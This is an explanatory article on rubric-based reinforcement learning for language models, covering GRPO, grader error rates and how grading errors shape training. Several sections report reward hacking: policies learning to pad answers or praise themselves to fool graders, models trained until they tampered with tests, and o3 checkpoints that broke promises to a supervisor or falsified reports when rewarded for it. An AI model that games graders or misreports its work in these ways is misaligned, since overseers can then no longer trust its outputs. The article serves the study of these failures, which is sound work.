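# How grader quality limits reward, and whether reasoning models should be the graders

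## How does a grader's verdict become a reward?

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains large language models on tasks that have no single correct answer. The model in training (the policy) writes several answers to a prompt. A second model (the grader) checks each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that prompt. A formula then turns the grader's verdicts into a number, the reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. The method in this form dates from 2025, when Gunjal, Wang and colleagues applied it to medicine and science in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

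### Tasks that a program can check, and tasks that it cannot

Reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming often does not need a grader. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train a reasoning model (a model trained to write out a chain of thought before it answers). For a mathematics problem, the policy must put its final answer in a box, and a simple rule compares that answer with the known result. For a programming problem, a compiler runs the policy's code against test cases. DeepSeek's researchers did not use learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen large training runs end in reward hacking, where the reward rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not.

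A program can also grade answers incorrectly. Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added*, audited the test code in his own experiments and found that, for one benchmark, it defined the checking function but never called it. Wrong programs passed because no tests ran, and Fetanat discarded the three models trained with the faulty reward. Still, such an error is confined to a few lines of code, where an auditor can find it and fix it once for all answers.

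Such lines of code can't check medical advice. Suppose a parent asks what to do about a child who has been vomiting since yesterday. A good reply identifies the likely cause, explains how to care for the child, warns of the signs that call for a hospital and recommends nothing harmful, but two good doctors would word it quite differently. Similarly, two competent lawyers may write good memos that rely on different precedents or even reach different conclusions. Comparing strings can't measure the qualities that matter in such answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) lists factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning quality, all of which count at the same time.

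The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides questions into three groups. Questions in the first can be settled by a rule. Questions in the second have a known answer that can be worded in different ways, so a model must decide whether a response matches it. Questions in the third, such as creative writing, have no definitive answer.

The division matters because progress has been uneven across it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. The evaluation group METR found something similar in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report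 in MIT Technology Review. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is itself a grading task. The same article offers a reason for the gap, which is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Rubrics are an attempt to apply it there by breaking one vague question ("is this a good answer?") into many narrower ones.

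### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy samples a group of answers to each prompt, with some randomness so that the answers differ. Fetanat used 8 answers per prompt, and Gunjal and colleagues used 16. *DeepSeek-R1* also used 16, with 32 questions per step, for a total of 512 answers.

The grader then receives the prompt, one answer and the rubric, and marks each criterion as met or not met. Some set-ups also give it a reference answer, which is a correct or exemplary answer that the policy never sees. The grader need not be larger than the policy. In *PaperGym* (2026), which trains models to write research plans, the grader is a frozen copy of the model that training started from.

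Criteria carry weights, and the weights may be negative. The medical benchmark of Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, uses a scale from −10 to 10 and reserves the extremes for details on which a patient's life could depend. One of its positive criteria rewards an answer for identifying norovirus as the likely cause of an illness; a negative one penalises it for suggesting antibiotics against a viral infection. Mahmoud and colleagues combine the verdicts as follows, where w is a criterion's weight and g is 1 if the grader returns "met" and 0 if it returns "not met":

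reward = [ sum of w × g over the positive criteria + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over the negative criteria ] ÷ [ sum of |w| over all criteria ]

An answer thus earns a positive criterion's weight by meeting it and a negative criterion's weight by not meeting it, and the reward always lies between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a task a program can check is the simplest case of this scheme, because it has one criterion, with a weight of 1, and the program supplies the verdict. They also tried having the grader read the whole rubric and give one overall mark from 1 to 10. The designer then doesn't have to choose exact weights, but can't see how much each criterion contributed.

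The reward alone does not yet tell the training algorithm what to do, since 0.7 may be a fine score on a hard prompt and a poor one on an easy prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, settles this by comparing each answer with the others in its group. Each answer receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

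Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) replaces such groups with fresh samples.

Last comes the update. For every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer, the algorithm computes the ratio p between the token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. It then adjusts the policy to increase

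min( p × advantage, clip(p, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage ) − β × divergence

The clipping limits how far any one batch can move the policy. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* uses settings under which a token in a good answer gets no further credit once its probability has grown by 28%. The second term, scaled by β, penalises the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually the model that training started from.

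### A worked example

This example uses the parent's question about the vomiting child, a rubric of four criteria and a group of three answers. The weights and verdicts are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a virus such as norovirus as the likely cause | +3 | met | not met | met |
| Advises small, frequent sips of rehydration solution | +4 | met | met | not met |
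| Lists the signs of dehydration that need urgent care | +5 | met | met | met |
| Recommends antibiotics | −8 | not met | not met | met |
| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Advantage | | +0.98 | +0.39 | −1.37 |

The weights add up to 20, ignoring the minus sign. Answer A earns all 20 points. Answer B loses 3 for leaving out the cause, so its reward is 17/20. Answer C earns only 3 for the cause and 5 for the warning signs, so its reward is 8/20. The mean of the three rewards is 0.75, and the answers differ from it by +0.25, +0.10 and −0.35. The standard deviation is the square root of (0.0625 + 0.01 + 0.1225)/3, or about 0.255. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation gives the last row.

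Every token of an answer shares that answer's advantage. The update makes Answer C's list of warning signs less likely along with its advice on antibiotics, even though the list was correct. The grader gave four separate verdicts on that answer, but the policy receives only one number. Training can separate the good parts from the bad only by using many other groups, in which those parts occur in other combinations.

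An answer's advantage also depends on the other answers in its group. If answer B is grouped with two answers as good as A, the rewards become 1.00, 1.00 and 0.85, and B's advantage becomes −1.41, although neither the answer nor any verdict on it has changed. That is a slightly larger penalty than C received for recommending antibiotics, because the second group's standard deviation is so small. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a known bias of GRPO, which inflates advantages wherever a group's scores lie close together. Some researchers have proposed not dividing by the standard deviation, but the textbook notes that this would give less weight to prompts on which only a few answers succeed, and those prompts may be among the most instructive.

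Published reward formulas differ in one detail that matters little. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the penalties from the points earned and divides by the positive weights only. In the example, this gives rewards of 1.00, 0.75 and 0.00 instead of 1.00, 0.85 and 0.40. The advantages are exactly the same, because both formulas scale and shift the same weighted sum, and GRPO removes any scaling or shift. The equivalence fails if the formula also sets negative scores to zero, as Yan and colleagues do in their benchmark. An answer that recommended antibiotics and met no other criterion would then score 0 instead of −0.67, the same as answer C, though it is clearly worse.

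### Verdicts at once, verdicts after reasoning, and comparisons

Graders differ in what they write before the verdict. Some write nothing, such as the reward models that DeepSeek trained for helpfulness and safety in *DeepSeek-R1*, which output a single number for each answer. When a grader does write text, the order matters, because each word a language model produces can depend only on the text before it. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), the grader is prompted to give "true" or "false" for each criterion and then a one-sentence reason. Because the reason comes after the verdict, it cannot improve the verdict.

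Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, recommends prompting the grader to explain its reasoning step by step before it gives a score, and reports that this makes grading more accurate and easier to inspect. A reasoning model has learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. It does this even when the prompt asks for the verdict first, because its chain of thought comes before the visible output. Many reasoning models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how long they think. For a criterion such as "recommends a safe dose for the child's weight", a reasoning model can find the weight in the prompt, work out the safe dose and compare it with the one in the answer, while a grader that responds at once has to get all of that right in a single pass.

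Rubric grading is normally pointwise, meaning that the grader judges each answer alone. In pairwise grading, it sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Comparison can be easier. Rezaei and colleagues found that a model proposed new criteria during training more readily from two answers side by side than from one. But comparison also introduces biases, such as a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first. To offset this, DeepSeek's researchers had the grader judge each pair four times, with the answers in random order, when building training data for their helpfulness model. They averaged the four judgements and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. Pairwise grading also scales badly, since 16 answers need 16 pointwise gradings but 120 comparisons to cover every pair.

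### Measuring whether a grader is right

When no program can check an answer, researchers usually test a grader by having experts judge the same criteria and counting how often their verdicts match the grader's. HealthBench, the first large rubric set written by experts, made this possible for medicine. Researchers in this area repeatedly use four measures of agreement.

- Percentage agreement is the share of verdicts on which the grader and the expert coincide.
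- Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond what two judges would reach by chance, given how often each of them says "met", as a fraction of the most that they could have reached beyond chance.
- Macro-F1 scores the grader separately on "met" and on "not met", from 0 to 1 and counting both missed cases and false alarms, and averages the two scores so that the rarer verdict counts as much as the commoner one.
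- Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement observed with the disagreement expected by chance, and it works for any number of judges even if some verdicts are missing.

Raw percent agreement is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a physician marks 90 of 100 criteria as met and 10 as not met, and a grader marks all 100 as met. They agree 90% of the time, but the grader has missed all 10 unmet criteria. Its kappa is 0, its macro-F1 is 0.47 and its alpha is just below 0.

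Kappa can err in the opposite direction and understate agreement. If two physicians both say "met" on 92 of 100 criteria, both say "not met" on 2 and split on the other 6, they agree 94% of the time, but kappa is only 0.37 because chance alone would produce most of that agreement. Yan and colleagues call this the "Kappa Paradox" and compare their physicians with each other using Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and would be 0.93 in this example. So a kappa from one study and a percentage from another are hard to compare without knowing how common each verdict was.

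The training loop uses none of these figures. The algorithm treats every verdict as correct, and the policy learns whatever the verdicts reward. A grader that was adequate at the start may also become inadequate as the policy improves. *DeepSeekMath* allowed for this possibility by retraining its reward model on the policy's newer answers. This raises two questions. The first is how far the grader's ability limits the reward, especially on criteria that take training in medicine, law or physics to judge. The second is whether the grader should therefore be a reasoning model, given that it must judge every criterion of every answer at every step.

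## How do grading errors change what the model learns?

A grader can pass a criterion that the answer does not meet (a false positive) or fail one that it does meet (a false negative). The harm from either error depends largely on whether something in the answer causes it. Errors that affect all answers equally mostly slow training down, but when an answer can trigger errors, the policy learns to trigger them.

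### Errors that strike all answers alike

Suppose that the policy's answers meet a certain criterion with probability p. The grader returns "met" with probability t when an answer meets the criterion and with probability f when it does not. Counting "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, the expected verdict is

p × t + (1 − p) × f = f + (t − f) × p

If a grader passes good answers with probability t and bad answers with probability f, and a fraction p of the model's answers are good, the expected reward is f + (t − f)p. A perfect grader has t = 1 and f = 0, so the expected reward is p. For any other grader, the constant f disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean, but the factor t − f shrinks the difference that training needs to detect. If t = 0.95 and f = 0.10, an improvement in p raises the expected reward by only 85% as much as it would with a perfect grader. The reward favors bad answers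 only if the grader passes them more often than good ones (f > t).

If t and f are equal, the verdicts carry no information. The grader in the previous section that marked all 100 criteria as met had a t and f of 1, so a policy could learn nothing from it, even though it agreed with the physician 90% of the time.

Now take a rubric of ten equally weighted criteria, and suppose that answer A truly meets six of them and answer B meets five. With t = 0.95 and f = 0.10, the expected scores are

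A: 6 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.10 = 6.10
B: 5 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.10 = 5.25

The true gap of 1 has shrunk to 0.85 on average. Actual scores also vary around their averages, and the difference between A's score and B's has a standard deviation of about 1.15. A wins 64% of the time, ties 25% and loses 11%, which is a win rate of about 77% if a tie counts as half a win. Whenever B wins, the update favours the worse answer. But these errors don't consistently favour any kind of answer, so they tend to cancel out over many groups. A longer rubric would also make them rarer. With forty criteria in the same proportions, A's win rate would rise to about 93%.

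In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out what such errors do to GRPO when each answer is simply right or wrong. On average, the advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by (t − f)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. So the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero if t is greater than f, stays the same if they are equal, and grows towards one if t is smaller. As long as t is greater than f, errors change the speed of learning but not where it ends up. With t − f = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with an error-free grader.

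They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and flipping the automatic test results at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. After 1,410 steps, the results were as follows.

| t | f | t − f | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
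| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Learning stalled and reversed where the theory predicted. The runs were too short to show whether a policy trained with a noisy grader eventually becomes as accurate as one trained with a perfect grader.

Of the two graders with t − f = 0.3, the one that made only false positives did worse, and the formula suggests why. When about 13% of answers are right, as at the start of these runs, a grader that only misses right answers gives right answers an average advantage 1.56 higher than wrong ones. With a grader that passes 70% of wrong answers, the gap is only 0.68, because the undeserved rewards increase the standard deviation. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports the same asymmetry at lower error rates. A GRPO-trained model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 48.4 to 47.8 with 10% false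 negatives and to 46.8 with 10% false positives.

### Errors that an answer can provoke

Padding answer B in the ten-criteria example with relevant-sounding text doesn't satisfy any more criteria, but it makes the grader more lenient and raises f to 0.40 for B alone. B's expected score is then 5 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.40 = 6.75, which is higher than A's 6.10, so training reinforces the worse answer. The table compares this grader with two whose errors do not depend on the answer.

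| Grader | Share of verdicts that are wrong | Expected score of A | Expected score of B | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.95, f = 0.10 for both answers | 7% | 6.10 | 5.25 | 77% |
| The same, but f = 0.40 for padded B | 15% | 6.10 | 6.75 | 33% |
| t = 0.80, f = 0.20 for both answers | 20% | 5.60 | 5.00 | 63% |

The grader in the last row makes the most mistakes but still favours the better answer. Neither an overall error rate nor percentage agreement with experts shows this difference. Averaging over more criteria doesn't help either. With forty criteria instead of ten, padded B would win about 82% of the time rather than 67%, because a longer rubric makes the grader's preference more consistent whether or not it is correct.

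Training can lead the policy to exploit systematic grading errors without intending to. Some answers in a group happen to contain more padding than others. If padding raises the reward, those answers receive positive advantages and the policy pads a little more in the next batch. It then samples some answers with even longer padding, which training can reinforce in turn. Random errors don't build up this way, because an answer that benefits from one has no feature that will raise the reward again.

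*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty graders, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on the prompt or any other property of the answer. It is systematic if its probability depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A systematic false positive becomes exploitable when the policy can produce the property that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it. Rezaei and colleagues describe a case that other researchers had observed in rubric training, in which policies began to praise their own answers with sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and graders often then marked the advice as relevant.

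*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) tested systematic grading errors in controlled experiments on arithmetic. Systematic false negatives had much the same effect as random noise, but systematic false positives caused anything from a plateau below the achievable accuracy to collapse. This is probably because a policy can avoid a format that the grader wrongly rejects and still solve the problem, whereas a trick that the grader wrongly accepts lets it earn reward without solving the problem. The outcome depended on the pattern of errors rather than the overall error rate, which makes the damage hard to predict before training.

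Missing criteria in a rubric have a similar effect even if every verdict is correct. Rezaei and colleagues describe a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a criterion that rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid gets the same full marks as one without it. They also prove that the difference between the update that training makes and the one it would make with a complete rubric is at most the total weight of the missing criteria, multiplied by a measure of how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters.

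### Errors among the best answers

It also matters where on the scale of quality the errors fall. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analysed a policy that has fully optimised its reward minus a penalty, scaled by β, for drifting from its starting point. Such a policy produces each answer with its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. They assumed that the true quality of the original policy's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the grader's rewards have the same even spread but may put the answers in the wrong order. Their theorem then gives

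average true quality after training = ∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du ÷ ∫ e^(u/β) du

where both integrals run from 0 to 1 and q(u) is the true quality of the answers to which the grader gives reward u. In plain words, the result is a weighted average of quality, and the weights grow exponentially with the reward. The theorem also shows that the policy drifts equally far from its starting point whatever order the grader puts the answers in.

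If β is 0.1, for example, the tenth of answers with the highest rewards carries 63% of the weight, and the tenth with the lowest rewards carries less than 0.01%. A grader that ranks every answer correctly raises average quality from 0.50 to 0.90. Average quality still reaches 0.90 if the grader ranks the worse half of the answers backwards, but only 0.60 if it ranks the better half backwards. Both faulty graders misorder a quarter of all pairs, so a test that counted correctly ordered pairs would rate them the same.

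In calculations by Zhang and colleagues, a grader that correctly ordered only the top 10% of answers and misgraded the rest soon came close to the best achievable result as the policy moved away from its starting point. But the theorem applies only when reward depends on true quality alone, so it doesn't cover cases like the padded answer, where two answers of equal quality get different rewards.

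Rubrics seem to be least reliable on strong answers, where reliability matters most according to the theorem. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the prompts alone, then checked whether the resulting rewards picked the same winner as a direct comparison by a judge model. The two agreed on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties count as wrong, so 40.3% doesn't mean that the rubrics did worse than guessing. But a tie is still a failure if the aim is to tell an excellent answer from a good one. When the researchers refined the rubrics by having GPT-4.1 look for differences between pairs of very good answers, agreement on the stronger model's pairs rose to as much as 49.2%.

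Refining the rubrics also improved the trained policy. On health questions, a policy trained with the initial rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons with a stronger model, while one trained with the most thoroughly refined rubrics won 34.4%. In longer runs, the policy trained with the initial rubrics peaked early and then got worse, and refinement delayed the decline. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, which may exaggerate the improvement, but scores on HealthBench, which uses expert-written rubrics, also rose from 0.30 to 0.35.

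These results suggest that testing a grader on ordinary answers will make it look better than it is, because as the policy improves, more of its answers fall in the range where the grader has the most trouble telling them apart.

### Why an accurate grader can still teach slowly

GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so a grader must give the answers clearly different rewards as well as rank them correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this requirement in reward models that give each answer a single number. It defines accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the grader ranks correctly, and reward variance as a measure of how widely the rewards spread over the answers the policy is likely to write. A grader that ranks every answer correctly but gives them all nearly the same reward has perfect accuracy and almost no variance.

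The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is provably at least proportional to the variance of the reward raised to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of a thousand, this minimum time grows tenfold. For a simplified policy with a separate adjustable score for every possible answer, training with a perfectly accurate grader can provably be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost wholly inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate grader works because it gives one good answer a much higher reward than all the others, even though it ranks the others wrongly.

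Their experiments trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters and used a separate reward model as the standard of true quality. One grader had perfect accuracy but a reward variance of only 0.111, because the researchers had squeezed its rewards together. Another ordered only 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.630, and it raised true quality considerably faster. Across the graders, the correlation with improvement after one pass through the data was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy mattered more as training went on, with true quality levelling off sooner and sometimes falling under imperfect graders.

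GRPO partly solves this problem by dividing by the standard deviation, which spreads out rewards that are close together. But the division also magnifies the grader's random errors, and the model still learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward. In rubric grading, this happens when the answers all meet the same criteria, or when the grader is too lenient or too crude to distinguish them.

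Reward variance also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues proved that the better of two graders for training one policy can be the worse for training another, and they observed this with public reward models. Early in training, a criterion may distinguish between a policy's answers, but a few hundred steps later every answer may meet it. We therefore can't use a fixed ranking of graders to determine which one will teach a particular policy best.

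### Planting a bias and watching the policy find it

In ordinary training, researchers seldom know which biases a grader has, so they can't tell when the policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting the bias themselves. In their environment, called CHERRL, one grader scores the answer against the rubric. A second checks for a single irrelevant feature and returns 1 if it is present and 0 if not. The reward is

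reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus for the feature

The policy receives only the total reward, but the researchers record both of its parts. Reward hacking shows up as a total that keeps rising while the rubric score stalls or falls.

The researchers planted four biases, one at a time: a preference for particular words, for phrases of blessing, for self-praise and for a set output format. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both graders were the larger Qwen3.5-27B. They tested each bias on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench's health questions, for a total of eight settings. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of them. In the other two (blessings in instruction following and the set format in health), the researchers suspect the feature was too rare in the policy's answers for the policy to learn to exploit it in the training time available.

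They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the gap between total reward and rubric score had widened and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. The table gives that step for each of the six runs and the trained model's score on a test of the same skill (IFBench for instruction following, HealthBench for health). Training without a planted bias raised the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4.

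| Task | Feature rewarded | Odds ratio in early training | Step at which hacking began | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Set format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
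| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. On both tasks, the policy found the features with higher ratios sooner. This fits the way GRPO assigns credit, since a feature that tends to occur in good answers shares their advantage and becomes more common as they do. There were only six runs, but the order stayed the same when the researchers changed the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 or 1.0. A larger bonus only made the hacking start earlier.

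Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage, leaving both models performing well below their starting level. Nothing was visibly wrong for more than 400 steps, so a short trial run would have missed it. Once hacking began, the rewarded feature spread quickly in every run except the one that rewarded a set format. Wang and colleagues attribute the exception to the format being harder to produce. When they asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

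The set-up is simpler than real training because each run had only one planted bias, which added the same bonus to every answer with the feature. The "clean" rubric score excludes this bonus, but it comes from a language model that may have other biases. Still, the experiment shows that a policy of modest size can find an arbitrary bias in its grader from the reward alone within a few hundred steps.

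### Policies that aim at the grader

The policies in these experiments could have found the biases by trial and error alone. A more capable policy may also form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on those beliefs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and measures it in OpenAI's reasoning model o3, using checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from four stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training.

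Reward-seeking is hard to observe directly, because a model that tries to satisfy the grader and one that tries to help the user behave alike as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. To separate the two, the researchers trained one copy of a checkpoint on invented articles, memos and papers saying that the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. If the copy taught that the grader rewards a style uses it more than the copy taught that users prefer it, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'. Other pairs of copies tested the grader against OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and in most tests it identified that party correctly.

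During the o3 run, checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader on average across 14 coding evaluations. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a clear rise on short Python tasks but mixed results on some others.

The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, but 9% of the time after learning the reverse. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

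The effect was stronger in two models that had already learned to reward hack. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them on coding tasks until they learned to tamper with the tests. The one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's supposed coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

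The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and none of the graders used rubrics. If the result carries over to rubric training, a policy can find a grader's weaknesses by reasoning about what the grader is likely to accept, instead of having to discover them by chance. More training examples may not prevent this, because wherever the grader judges correctly, a policy that aims for the grader's approval can write the same answer, and earn the same reward, as one that aims for a good answer.

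## Which criteria need expert judgement, and how much of it can the rubric supply?

A grader's error rate varies by criterion. Some criteria need only careful reading, while others need the expertise of a doctor, a lawyer or a physicist. The difference depends partly on the subject and partly on how much of the answer the rubric's author has already written down.

### What the grader has to know

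A presence criterion tests whether the answer contains a specific fact. For example, ProfBench, a benchmark whose rubrics come from professionals, has a finance task in which the answer must state that a breach of the liquidity policy could hurt the rating. A grader can check this without understanding liquidity or credit ratings, because the rubric's author has already decided that the claim is true and worth including.

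An equivalence criterion also requires the grader to know whether two phrasings mean the same thing in the field. The rubric for the vomiting child required the answer to name a virus such as norovirus. If an answer gives the cause as "stomach flu", the grader must know that this is a common name for viral gastroenteritis, not influenza. The grader may also have to interpret notation. A question in the medical training set of Gunjal and colleagues gives a patient's base deficit as −40 mEq/L. Strictly, that would mean too little acid in the blood, but a specialist would see from the other values that the author meant a deficit of 40, which means far too much acid.

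A correctness criterion requires a calculation, diagnosis or argument to be right but doesn't give the right answer, so the grader has to know it already or work it out. Examples are "recommends a safe dose" and "draws a sound conclusion from the precedents".

The wording of a criterion can leave unclear whether it tests for presence or correctness. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "include all relevant clinical facts", which a grader can apply only if it knows those facts, with "include guidance on acetaminophen dosage for the user's weight of 50kg". The second is much more specific but doesn't give the dose. Read literally, it tests only for presence, so any dose would satisfy it, including a dangerous one. Its writer presumably meant it to test for correctness, which requires the grader to know how much acetaminophen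 a person of 50 kg can take.

### Rewriting a criterion so that the grader needs less expertise

Gunjal and colleagues try to remove the need for expertise altogether. Their rule is that a grader should be able to assess each criterion by itself, without domain knowledge. The question with the base deficit shows how this works. The patient is a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. As a correctness criterion, the main requirement might be

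"Recommends a safe and effective dose of bicarbonate for the first four hours."

To apply it, a grader would have to know the formula for the total deficit (base deficit × weight × 0.3) and calculate 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. It would also have to know that doctors replace only part of this at first, because rapid correction is dangerous, and decide how large that part should be. The actual rubric instead requires the answer to recommend about 150 mEq over the first four hours, so the grader only has to look for that recommendation.

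The rewriting can cause well-reasoned answers to fail. A physician who preferred to replace half of the calculated deficit at first would give 390 mEq. An answer that recommended this dose would fail however good its reasons, and training would make such answers less likely.

Errors that nobody listed are also not penalized. An answer could meet all seven criteria of this rubric and then advise giving calcium through the same intravenous line, where calcium and bicarbonate form a precipitate. A physician would object at once, but the reward would stay the same. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes this as a general effect of telling graders what to attend to, which lets them ignore everything else. Rubric writers can add negative criteria for likely mistakes, but they have to guess the mistakes first.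 When Gunjal and colleagues removed the model-written negative criteria from their rubrics, the trained policy scored 37.2% on HealthBench, the same as with them. They suggest that predicting a model's worst errors often takes human intuition and domain expertise.

A rubric can also pass on its author's ignorance. One of the science questions in the same work asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. There is no such word, and the question's author probably meant "emulsifiers." A chemist would have corrected it, but the model that wrote the rubric copied it into a criterion with a weight of 4 out of 5, so an answer earns credit for explaining what immulcifiers do.

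### When the grader has the official answer

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested how much the grader's ability matters once someone has written the answer down. The test used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations in eight subjects, including physics, civics and Chinese. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, first extracted each question, its official answer and any scoring criteria from the examiners' published files. Lin calls both the official answer and the scoring criteria the "rubric", though most other researchers would call the official answer a reference answer.

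The graders were six cheap configurations: GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort. All six answered the questions, and each then graded every answer sheet three times. For reference, they also graded a blank sheet, which scored zero in all 432 gradings, and a sheet of official answers, which averaged 0.990 of full marks.

The choice of answer explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and the choice of grader explained 0.2%. Most of the rest came from particular graders scoring particular answers differently. When Luna put more effort into answering, its average score rose from 0.790 to 0.934. When a model put more effort into grading, the average score it gave changed by at most 0.006. Lin also tried two frontier models as graders, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each at the same three levels of effort. Their scores differed from the cheap graders'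 consensus by 0.030 to 0.039 per answer, no more than the cheap graders differed from one another.

Lin then removed parts of the guidance for 12 of the questions and had the six cheap graders mark the same answers again. The measure of reliability was the intraclass correlation:

reliability = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance between graders + remaining variance)

It is 1 if the graders are interchangeable and 0 if the scores reflect no real difference between answers. The table's last column shows how far apart the graders placed the different models' answers, as a median over the five questions where the answers clearly differed.

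| What the grader received | Reliability | Rise in average score | Spread between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 0.016 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | 0.074 | 68% |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference to reliability. Removing the official answer as well made the graders more lenient and less consistent, and reasoning effort began to matter. Luna's scores then differed from the full-rubric consensus by 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort, so the extra reasoning narrowed the gap by only about a fifth.

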